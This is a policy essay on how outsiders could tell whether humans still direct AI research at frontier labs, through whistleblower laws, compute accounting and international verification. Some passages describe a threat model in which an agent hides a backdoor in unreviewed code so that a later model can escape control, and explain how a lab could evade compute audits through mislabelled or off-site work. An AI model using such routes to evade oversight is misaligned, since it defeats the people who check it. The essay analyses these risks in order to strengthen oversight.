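Suppose one of the five code reviewers in the invented team, who now has three minutes for each change, first raises the problem with a manager. At OpenAI, a similar warning seems to have got no further than management. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats to Sam Altman about two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied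 that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The executives had heard the objection, so checking only whether staff could raise concerns would have revealed nothing wrong.

If the manager does nothing, the reviewer may be able to use the anonymous internal channel that California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide. Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the company must give whoever made the report monthly updates. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. A director might therefore first see the complaint almost three months after the reviewer made it.

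The law protects the anonymity of reports only weakly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify who wrote a report. If the complaint is about three-minute reviews on a team of five, the company has only five likely authors to consider. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. A reviewer with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the procedure, lose anonymity and have no claim under this law after a dismissal.

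The reviewer could instead report to the state's Attorney General, who has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General's office to keep the reviewer's identity confidential. The law also protects reports to "a federal authority" but does not define the term, which in LawAI's view may not include members of Congress.

The reviewer's remaining option is the press. A journalist can publish a story that an official would set aside, but cannot demand the lab's review logs. SB 53 also does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, so the reviewer would be risking their career on a story that the company could deny.

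### Would the loss of human direction qualify?

The table shows how four sets of rules would apply to the invented team, assuming no harm has occurred, nobody has broken a law, and the lab never promised a particular standard of review.

| Rules | Who has protection | What they may report | The three-minute approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Only with reasonable cause to link them to a possible catastrophe |
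| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | A suspected breach of any law | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | Arguable |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, if the danger is specific enough |

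The short definition of a covered employee in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* doesn't make clear who qualifies. LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The invented team's reviewers check ordinary code changes, so they could not be sure they were covered.

Whistleblowers would also have to connect unread code to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 sets. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. A reviewer could argue that an agent might hide a backdoor in code that nobody reads, and that a later model might use it to escape the company's control. That danger is foreseeable, but it may not be "specific and substantial", and most engineers would not want to risk their jobs to find out.

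A broken promise is much easier to report. If the lab's safety framework promises informed review, three-minute approvals might breach it, and any employee may report the breach to a government agency. Employees may also report a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If a regulator persuaded a lab to describe its human review precisely, staff could therefore safely report departures from that description.

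SB 53 protects covered employees fairly well once they get to court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The fine for retaliation is small, at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. LawAI expects lawsuits for damages to deter retaliation better.

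*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for protection. The California State Assembly's analysis lists removing contractors as one of the changes. This is a serious gap, because labs often hire contractors to attack their models and test their safety. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of dangers that break no law, so a reviewer in a lab's New York office might have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

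In Europe, people with a professional connection to a model's developer can report to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) dates the channel's launch to the end of November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The inbox would be useful here because an official who reads that approvals take three minutes will want to know how many, on which team and since when. Legal protection against retaliation began on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

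The Directive has two advantages over SB 53 for someone reporting a loss of human direction. It treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach even if it is not strictly unlawful, and it can protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act also requires makers of the most advanced models to address the risk of "loss of human control", as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. A witness could argue that a lab whose reviewers no longer read agents' code is failing to address that risk. The lab could answer that the rule concerns models that escape control rather than lapses in code review, and no court has settled the point.

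The Directive may do little for an engineer employed in California, because it works through the national laws of EU countries and an American employer could dismiss the engineer under American rules. The AI Office might also be slow to follow up, since its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

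The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closest to covering the invented team. As introduced, it would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could report to Congress as well as to regulators, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. The reviewer would still have to explain why hasty approvals were a specific danger, but would not need to foresee a catastrophe.

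Congress had not enacted such protections by the autumn of 2026. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand the proposals before them. On September 16, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent Senate leaders a letter with its minimum demands for a federal AI law (ARI, 2026). The letter mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

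### From silence agreements to dismissals

A lab can discourage reports without forbidding them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Senators later pressed OpenAI about its agreements. A lawyer for the whistleblowers, quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, thought the senators' requests were not enough to undo the damage.

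SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities or to responsible colleagues. It does not itself prohibit an agreement that only bars someone from criticising the company in the press.

In the most disputed case of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside. Wang managed safety programmes.

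OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected a leak of model designs and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly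 bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has good reason to worry about leaks, and disappearing messages make it hard to find out what has been leaked.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while Korbak was trying to follow them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details from the materials he shared and checked with his managers. OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She replies that the company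 gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages and some may no longer exist. Either way, employees who talk to outside safety researchers have seen three colleagues lose their jobs without a full public explanation, and they cannot tell which of their own conversations might put their jobs at risk. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would take the company little effort and would make real breaches easier to prove.

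SB 53 probably would not have protected a conversation with METR, an outside evaluator. The law covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a responsible colleague. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak freely to METR, but an engineer who told a METR researcher that nobody reads the agents' code would be relying on company policy rather than this law. Legislators could fix that by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. They could also protect the evaluators themselves, since LawAI finds that SB 53 gives them no protection from retaliation.

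Even a good law is hard to enforce when the company gives another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

### Resigning and signing

Some employees make their concerns public when they resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning about existential risk, which went viral, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic's chief executive soon afterwards published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, so the company hardly disputed that the danger was serious. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital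 Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

These departures drew attention to AI risk, but a regulator could do little with a general judgment of a company's culture. A departing employee would give the regulator something to check by identifying one approval that nobody had examined, with its date and the name of the project. Such details are also the most likely to be covered by a confidentiality agreement.

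A joint statement is safer for the people who make it, since a company can't easily fire hundreds of them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees signed a letter, and Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI staff behind one petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, at 394. Petitions can show how widely staff share a worry, but a text that hundreds of people will sign has to leave out what only a few of them know, such as whether a particular training run had a proper review.

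### Automation leaves fewer witnesses

The chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know, and the formula for random audits works here too, with witnesses in place of audits. If each witness independently reports a problem with an invented probability of 2 percent, the chance of at least one report from 100 witnesses is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Ten witnesses give only:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

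| Witnesses | Each speaks up with probability 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |

If agents let a lab run a project with ten people instead of a hundred, the chance of a report falls by about four fifths, even if each person is just as willing to speak. To get back to 87 percent, each of the ten would have to be about nine times as willing. They may well be less willing, because a report is easier to trace in a small group and managers can choose people they trust for a secret project. At the same time, outsiders need witnesses more, because fewer people are checking more work.

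Assuming that witnesses act independently overstates the chance that someone in a large group will report. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a recent dismissal has frightened everyone into silence, and otherwise each person has a 4 percent chance of speaking up. The average is still 2 percent per person, but the chance of a report from 100 witnesses drops from 87 percent to about 49 percent. For ten witnesses it barely changes, from 18 percent to 17 percent. One badly handled dismissal can therefore remove most of the advantage a large lab gets from having many witnesses.

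Legislators can increase the number of potential witnesses as well as encourage existing ones. If 20 contractors and outside evaluators also saw the project and were each as willing to speak as the ten employees, the chance that at least one person would speak up would rise from 18 percent to 45 percent. This is a better argument for protecting contractors than fairness alone, because a lab that automates its research may keep using outside testers after it stops hiring researchers.

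The formula counts only whether someone speaks. It does not show whether the report is true or whether anyone acts on it.

### Checking whether a report is true

An honest witness can be wrong. A reviewer who complains that changes are approved in three minutes may not know that a colleague reviews the riskiest ones at length. An engineer may mistake an ordinary confidential project for a hidden one, or resent a manager who rejected a good idea. A rival could also gain from a false accusation that halted a lab's work for a month.

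A regulator should therefore turn each accusation into a specific claim that records or other people could contradict. For the three-minute approvals, it needs the times when reviewers opened and approved each change, and any rule for selecting the risky ones. For an ignored objection, it needs the original message and the manager's reply. For a hidden project, it could ask the witness which staff and computers were involved, then check the answers against the company's other records. A second witness adds most if the two have not discussed the matter, since two people repeating the same rumour are one source.

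European officials have begun to use the powers this would need. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026. California's Attorney General would have fewer such powers without a suspected breach of the law, and might have to rely on an embedded evaluator whom the lab had already admitted.

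A careless check could expose the source. If officials asked for the approval times of one five-person team a week after receiving a complaint, the lab could easily guess who had made it. They could instead ask for a month of approvals from every team, or put the same question to several labs. The additional records would take longer to read, but the broader request would hide the source among hundreds of reviewers and show whether the team's approval times were unusual.

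## Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting means recording how much computing power a lab has and what the lab does with it. A witness who reports a hidden project may know which data centre it uses, and an inspector can then look for the project in these records. Inspectors can also use the records without a tip-off, because every training run, experiment and agent occupies chips for some time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things outsiders could verify now or soon, partly because only a few companies have much of it.

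### From chips to a remainder

An auditor starts with the chips the lab owns or rents and works out how many hours of use they could have provided. The auditor then subtracts the hours that went to training, experiments, internal agents and customers, and any hours left over need an explanation.

Suppose a lab controls the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, so one newer chip may count as several. Over two weeks the lab has:

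100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 33.6 million chip-hours

| Entry | Million chip-hours | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 33.6 | Purchase and rental contracts, a count on site, electricity bills |
| Training large models | 10.0 | Job logs, code, datasets and saved copies of the models |
| Experiments | 8.0 | The same for a random sample, and who or what launched each job |
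| Internal agents | 4.0 | Account keys, transcripts and a list of the jobs the agents started |
| Customers | 8.0 | Traffic by account, and invoices that match it |
| Idle | 2.0 | Power readings and repair records |
| Unexplained | 1.6 | An answer from the lab |

The remainder is about 5 percent of the total, or some 4,800 chips running continuously. It may have an innocent cause, such as jobs that crashed before they wrote a log entry. Even an honest lab would have some remainder, so a report of exactly zero would look suspicious. The auditor would learn more by checking whether the remainder is growing and whether most of it comes from one building.

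The reported total matters most, because any chips the lab leaves out of it will also be missing from the remainder. A lab could run work on somebody else's machines, and there are many of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. An auditor would therefore also want cloud companies' records, which the lab does not write. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to hide, but that dispersed hardware is harder to detect.

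### Work under the wrong label

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how a lab could keep such accounts. Every workload gets an entry with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. The entry for a research job also lists its owner, code and datasets, with pointers to the agent that started it and to any agents or jobs it started. For customer traffic, the lab records the account, the model and whether it later trains on the exchange. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has paid for a service that stores no data.

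The lab then converts all its computing use to one unit, and people and AI classifiers sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. The lab publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented disclosure, 64 percent of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 2 percent to customer traffic that the lab also trains on, 4 percent to safeguards against misuse and 4 percent to other research. The remaining 7 percent is idle.

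"Capabilities" here covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The duplicate-code filter counts as capabilities research because its purpose is to make the model better at fixing bugs. A researcher might still want to file it under safety, since a model trained on cleaner code may write code that is easier to review. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary has many edge cases, but they think its exact position matters little as long as nobody can achieve large capability gains with computing power labeled as something else.

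Two of the loopholes that cause the most concern are the use of outside computers and the misclassification of capabilities research. Neither requires an outright lie. If one label attracts questions and another doesn't, teams will start to use the second for borderline projects, and after a year the accounts may be badly wrong even though nobody decided to falsify them. Some labels are easier to check than others. A chip that draws full power is not idle, even if the log lists it as idle, but only someone who reads the code can tell whether a "safety evaluation" is also a way of choosing between training methods.

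The proposal includes a spot check for this. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If a tenth of the computing power under those labels really served capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 would be a mislabelled project is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If the true share were 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is optimistic when the lab writes the descriptions. Reading the code behind a few of the projects would help.

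Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to police an agreed slowdown, which would give labs a strong motive to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, it comes to 6,000 chips at the invented lab. Suppose each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

6,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second

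10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^18) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days

In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25 training operations as one criterion for deciding which developers to regulate. California's threshold is 10^26. The 6,000 chips within the margin of error would need 16 months to reach it, but at a lab ten times the size, the same percentage margin would cover enough chips to reach it in 48 days. Auditors with good accounts could therefore detect a hidden programme on the scale of the declared one, but they could still miss a very large lab training a model big enough to fall under California's law.

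Where a lab publishes its figures also affects how carefully it checks them. Dean and Larsen would have labs start by publishing them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel that carries real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies more thoroughly if a false number could make them liable. That seems right when leaders don't know about a project or when teams have drifted into using convenient labels. Liability would do less to deter leaders who had approved a hidden project.

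### Signs of automation in the accounts

Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose come directly from computing records. The first, compute distribution, is how a lab divides its computing power among activities such as training, experiments, internal agents and customers. A shift towards internal agents suggests that AI is doing more of the research, especially if customers' use hasn't grown as fast.

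The comparison with customers is needed because a growing company uses more computing power for everything. Suppose agents' use rises from 1 million to 4 million chip-hours a fortnight. If customers' use rises from 8 million to 32 million, agents still use one eighth as much as customers, and the company may simply have grown. If customers' use stays at 8 million, agents go from using one eighth as much as customers to using half as much, and growth alone is a poor explanation.

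Even this comparison depends on what a lab includes. Inference means running a trained model, and Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference covers coding agents, evaluations and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. A lab that expanded its reinforcement learning would report a jump in internal inference even if agents had taken over no research, so the accounts should list research agents separately.

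Efficiency gains can hide an increase in the work agents do. If a lab's agents come to need a third as much computing power per task and the lab gives them twice as much work, their total use of computing power falls by a third. Chan and colleagues also warn that market conditions and investors' demands affect the balance between internal and external use, and that labs may classify their work differently.

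They consider the metric fairly easy to collect, because labs already track computing power closely to control costs and plan large training runs months ahead. Labs would still need software that classifies each job and each agent's log. Publishing the figures is harder, because rivals could learn from them how much computing power a lab has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many labs stopped disclosing even the computing power behind their initial training runs.

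The second metric is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Computing's share of a lab's research spending should rise as agents replace people, because the lab spends relatively more on chips and less on salaries. Labs already have the numbers for their budgets and taxes, and using standard tax definitions of research would make companies easier to compare. But several other changes can also raise the share. The table starts with an invented lab that spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else.

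| What changes | Computing | Other spending | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 billion | $2 billion | 80% |
| Agents replace half of the other spending | $8 billion | $1 billion | 89% |
| Computing prices rise by half | $12 billion | $2 billion | 86% |
| The lab adds $6 billion of training runs | $14 billion | $2 billion | 88% |

A regulator who saw only the last column could not tell which of these had happened. They could identify the second row from headcount and the fourth from compute distribution. A high capital share can also reflect waste, since a lab that leaves failed experiments running still pays for the chips.

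Automation can also increase spending on experiments, because a lab whose agents produce more ideas will want more chips to test them. Tadepalli concludes that this favours regulations that restrict computing power for research. Such a limit could slow research, but it would not keep people in charge of it, because a lab could give its agents all of a smaller budget.

### One week at Anthropic

From July 13 to 20, 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work and about 12 percent on AI-driven research, according to the company's published estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

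According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than frontier training, so safety's share of research computing does not directly measure the company's total effort on safety. The caveat is reasonable, since someone who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses very little computing power. The share could also fall while safety work expands. If research computing grew fourfold and safety's share halved, safety researchers would still have twice as many chip-hours. Publishing the chip-hours, or at least an index of how they change, would show whether computing for safety had grown.

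The 12 percent figure is more relevant to whether humans direct the research. By August, according to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's research work. Both figures could be right if agents mostly lead tasks that need little computing power, such as writing code and analysing results, while people keep control of the large training runs. That would be fairly reassuring. But if the AI-driven category covered only the chips that run the agents, and not the experiments the agents launch, AI could be shaping far more than 12 percent of the research. An auditor would need to see the rule for classifying jobs as AI-driven, and a sample of borderline jobs, before drawing either conclusion.

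One week is also a short sample for a lab that schedules training runs months in advance. A large run that happened to start on July 13 would have reduced every other share. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if labs agree to slow down. It wants embedded evaluators to monitor figures like these, but it dropped METR's planned check of the split between safety and capabilities. The 6 percent therefore still depends on the company's own classification.

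Outsiders can estimate a lab's total computing power more easily than they can break it down. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $10 billion would buy 4 billion chip-hours, or about 1.8 million chips running for the whole quarter. The true number could be quite different, because prices vary and some of the money pays for other infrastructure. Still, if Anthropic declared half that many chips, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest.

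Estimates of how a lab divides its computing power are rougher. In 2025, Epoch AI used reported spending to estimate that most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 had gone to experiments. Chan and colleagues note that estimates based on spending cannot track the finer details of how a lab uses its chips. Those details include who designed the experiments.

### Where Astra's chips went

When a company limits one model, much of that model's computing power can move to its other models, as happened after OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in August following preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after August 7, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

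These three figures also reveal how large Astra's share had been. If *A* is the Astra-class allocation before the restrictions and *B* is the allocation to all other models, then:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B ≈ 2.93 × A

A ÷ (A + B) ≈ 1 ÷ 3.93 ≈ 25 percent

Setting the original total at 100 makes the movement easier to see.

| Allocation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
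| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100.0 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The restrictions cut Astra-class work by more than half, but total use of computing power by only about 2 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. A company forced to accept a restriction would have even less reason to leave the spare chips unused.

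Chips cost money even when idle, and researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Their findings on one model often apply to another. A researcher who couldn't try the duplicate-code filter on Astra could try it on an older model and apply the result to Astra once the restrictions ended.

OpenAI's restrictions were meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a safer place, and moving work to other models is compatible with that purpose. A regulator who used the same kind of limit to slow research as a whole would probably not succeed.

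The data cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so the quarter is not Astra's share of the company's total computing power. They record the chips allocated to teams, which may differ from the chips the teams used. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers have reported finding other uses for the chips, but work on other models might have grown that week anyway.

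More than half of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 was meant for testing safety and security improvements. Part of the fall that followed may have come from those tests ending, and some chips may have moved from safety testing to ordinary research. Whether that happened can't be determined from figures sorted by model, so the accounts also need to record each job's purpose.

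Limiting capabilities research as a whole would prevent a lab from avoiding the limit by moving work from one model to another. In a second invented disclosure by Dean and Larsen, a lab that has agreed to slow down uses 20 percent of its computing power for capabilities research instead of 66 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The lab can therefore use the freed chips profitably. A limit of this kind would also make the definition of capabilities research much more important, because the limit wouldn't apply to projects classified as something else.

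### Checking a rival that might cheat

A lab that wants to be believed can open its logs to an auditor. But rivals in hostile countries need evidence that the other side could not easily fake, and neither side will hand over its own models or methods in exchange.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of the run to prove how it had produced that snapshot, and inspectors could check the proof by repeating parts of the run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The scheme remains a useful template, but it depends on trustworthy software inside the chips, and it was designed to catch forbidden training runs rather than to tell apart the experiments, agents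 and customer traffic in a modern lab.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need major investment in new infrastructure. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could start immediately, with international inspectors counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. Checking a chip's location remotely, for instance by timing its response to a signal, would require newly made chips or an extra processor beside each existing one.

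A count of chips doesn't show what they are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check. Devices on the data centre's network capture evidence of the work, and separate computers with no outside connection repeat some of that work to check whether the results match. The two sides don't need a chip that both trust. The design leaves the heavy calculation to ordinary hardware and confines the most security-critical jobs, such as comparing data, to much simpler devices. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, are a possible alternative if they mature.

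Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different numbers even when everyone is honest. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on how large a mismatch to tolerate and how to investigate a larger one, so that they don't mistake a hardware fault, such as a bad cable, for a treaty violation.

It is also difficult to distinguish permitted workloads from forbidden ones. A treaty might let companies keep serving customers with approved models, but *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that a verifier would then have to rule out secret training on the same chips. Even permitted use could be a problem, because an approved model can generate large amounts of training data for a new one.

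Some plans for an agreement between the United States and China deal with this by separating data centres into two kinds. One kind would only run approved models for customers. The other would house research, with auditors from both countries, and any agents doing AI research would have to run there. In the most open version, the public could see almost all the code, experiments and agents' reasoning, but not the models' weights. A more cautious version would show the full records only to auditors and publish redacted reports. Openness would let many more people catch mistakes, but it would also reveal research methods to anyone running a secret project.

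Either version would be far more useful than a chip count for checking whether humans direct the research, because inspectors could read it themselves. But most of what either would require does not exist yet.

| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Inspectors could start now, if the host lets them in |
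| Sampled workload logs | How a cooperative lab divides its computing power | A lab could start now, but could still cheat |
| Remote location checks | Where each chip is, without a visit | Needs new chips or added processors |
| Network monitoring and repeated calculations | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | A near-term design that still needs building and testing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, while revealing less | A possible later alternative |

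A domestic regulator has an easier task than a foreign rival because it can demand contracts and invoices, question staff under threat of penalty, and make repeat visits. For checking one American lab, the first two rows of the table would be a large improvement on what any government receives today.

### When a smaller project is enough

Compute accounting works best against projects that need many chips, but AI researchers keep finding ways to use fewer. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10 percent of the invented lab's computing power today, and that better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year.

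| | If the lab's fleet stays the same | If the fleet doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 10% |
| After one year | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| After two years | 1.1% | 0.3% |

With a 6 percent error in the accounts, the project would become too small to detect in about six months, or in less than four months if the fleet were also growing. Growth makes the project harder to detect because the same percentage error covers more chips each year.

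This applies to a project with a fixed goal, such as reproducing what the best models could do last year. A hidden programme that aimed to stay ahead of everyone else would have to keep up with competitors who are also becoming more efficient, and would probably still need a large share of a lab's chips. Auditors therefore have a better chance of detecting that kind of programme than one that reproduces an earlier result.

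In its June framework, Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would keep the rule focused on dangerous models. But a regulator has to know a model exists before anyone can test it, and finding undeclared models is one of the main reasons to count chips. Agents may also speed up the search for efficient methods, which would make compute accounting less effective just as labs came to depend more on automated research.

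### Who chose the experiment?

Even perfect accounts would leave out the decision that matters most here. Suppose a lab tests the duplicate-code filter with eight training runs, each using 64 chips for a day:

8 × 64 × 24 = 12,288 chip-hours

The test takes the same number of chip-hours whether a researcher or an agent thought of it. If an agent spent 20 chip-hours reading old results and ranking ideas before it settled on the filter, that would add less than 0.2 percent to the total. Choosing research takes much less computing power than carrying it out, so readers can learn almost nothing about who chose the research from even a fully accurate table of computing use.

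Dean and Larsen's pointers come closest to recording who designed an experiment, because they show whether an agent started each job. The share of experimental chip-hours in jobs that agents launched would be a rough proxy for the split that IFP wants labs to publish, between experiments designed by AI and by people. It could understate AI's role if people launch plans that agents wrote, or overstate it if an agent launches 500 runs that a researcher specified in detail. An auditor would have to look at the planning documents, or ask, to find out who designed the experiments.

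Computing records can help the auditor decide whom to question. Suppose that the 20 experiments that used the most computing at the invented lab took up 2 million of that fortnight's 8 million experimental chip-hours. The auditor could cover a quarter of the experimental computing by questioning the owners of those 20, in perhaps 30 hours of meetings. The auditor would also have good reason to question any team whose chip-hours per person had risen tenfold in a year.

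The records are stronger evidence about whether managers can stop the work. If a manager orders a halt, the chips involved should go idle, and an auditor can see from the logs how long that took and whether anything kept running. When OpenAI shut down its training service in July, the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. That drop is better proof than a written policy that the lab can halt training. An auditor should check the lab's total use during a halt, as well as use by the model that staff were told to stop, because the total barely changed in August.

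## What rivals and the public can find out for themselves

Chip records and staff interviews both require someone to grant access. Anyone can watch what a lab does in public, and the lab can't take that evidence back as it can an evaluator's laptop. The public evidence includes staff statements, outside estimates of computing power, hiring, releases, benchmark scores and securities filings. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also considers the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms make each chip more useful.

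| Public evidence | What would suggest automation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | The lab produces more research with the same number of researchers, or fewer | Tight funding, more contractors, or more chips per researcher |
| Job advertisements | Fewer openings for people who write code, and more for people who manage agents | New titles for old jobs, or a hiring freeze |
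| Release frequency | Shorter gaps between models | Smaller updates, or a competitor's launch |
| Benchmark trends | Faster gains on many unrelated tests | A new training method, or more practice on similar tasks |
| Securities filings | Warnings to investors about automated research, or spending that shifts from pay to computing | Cautious lawyers, or dearer chips |
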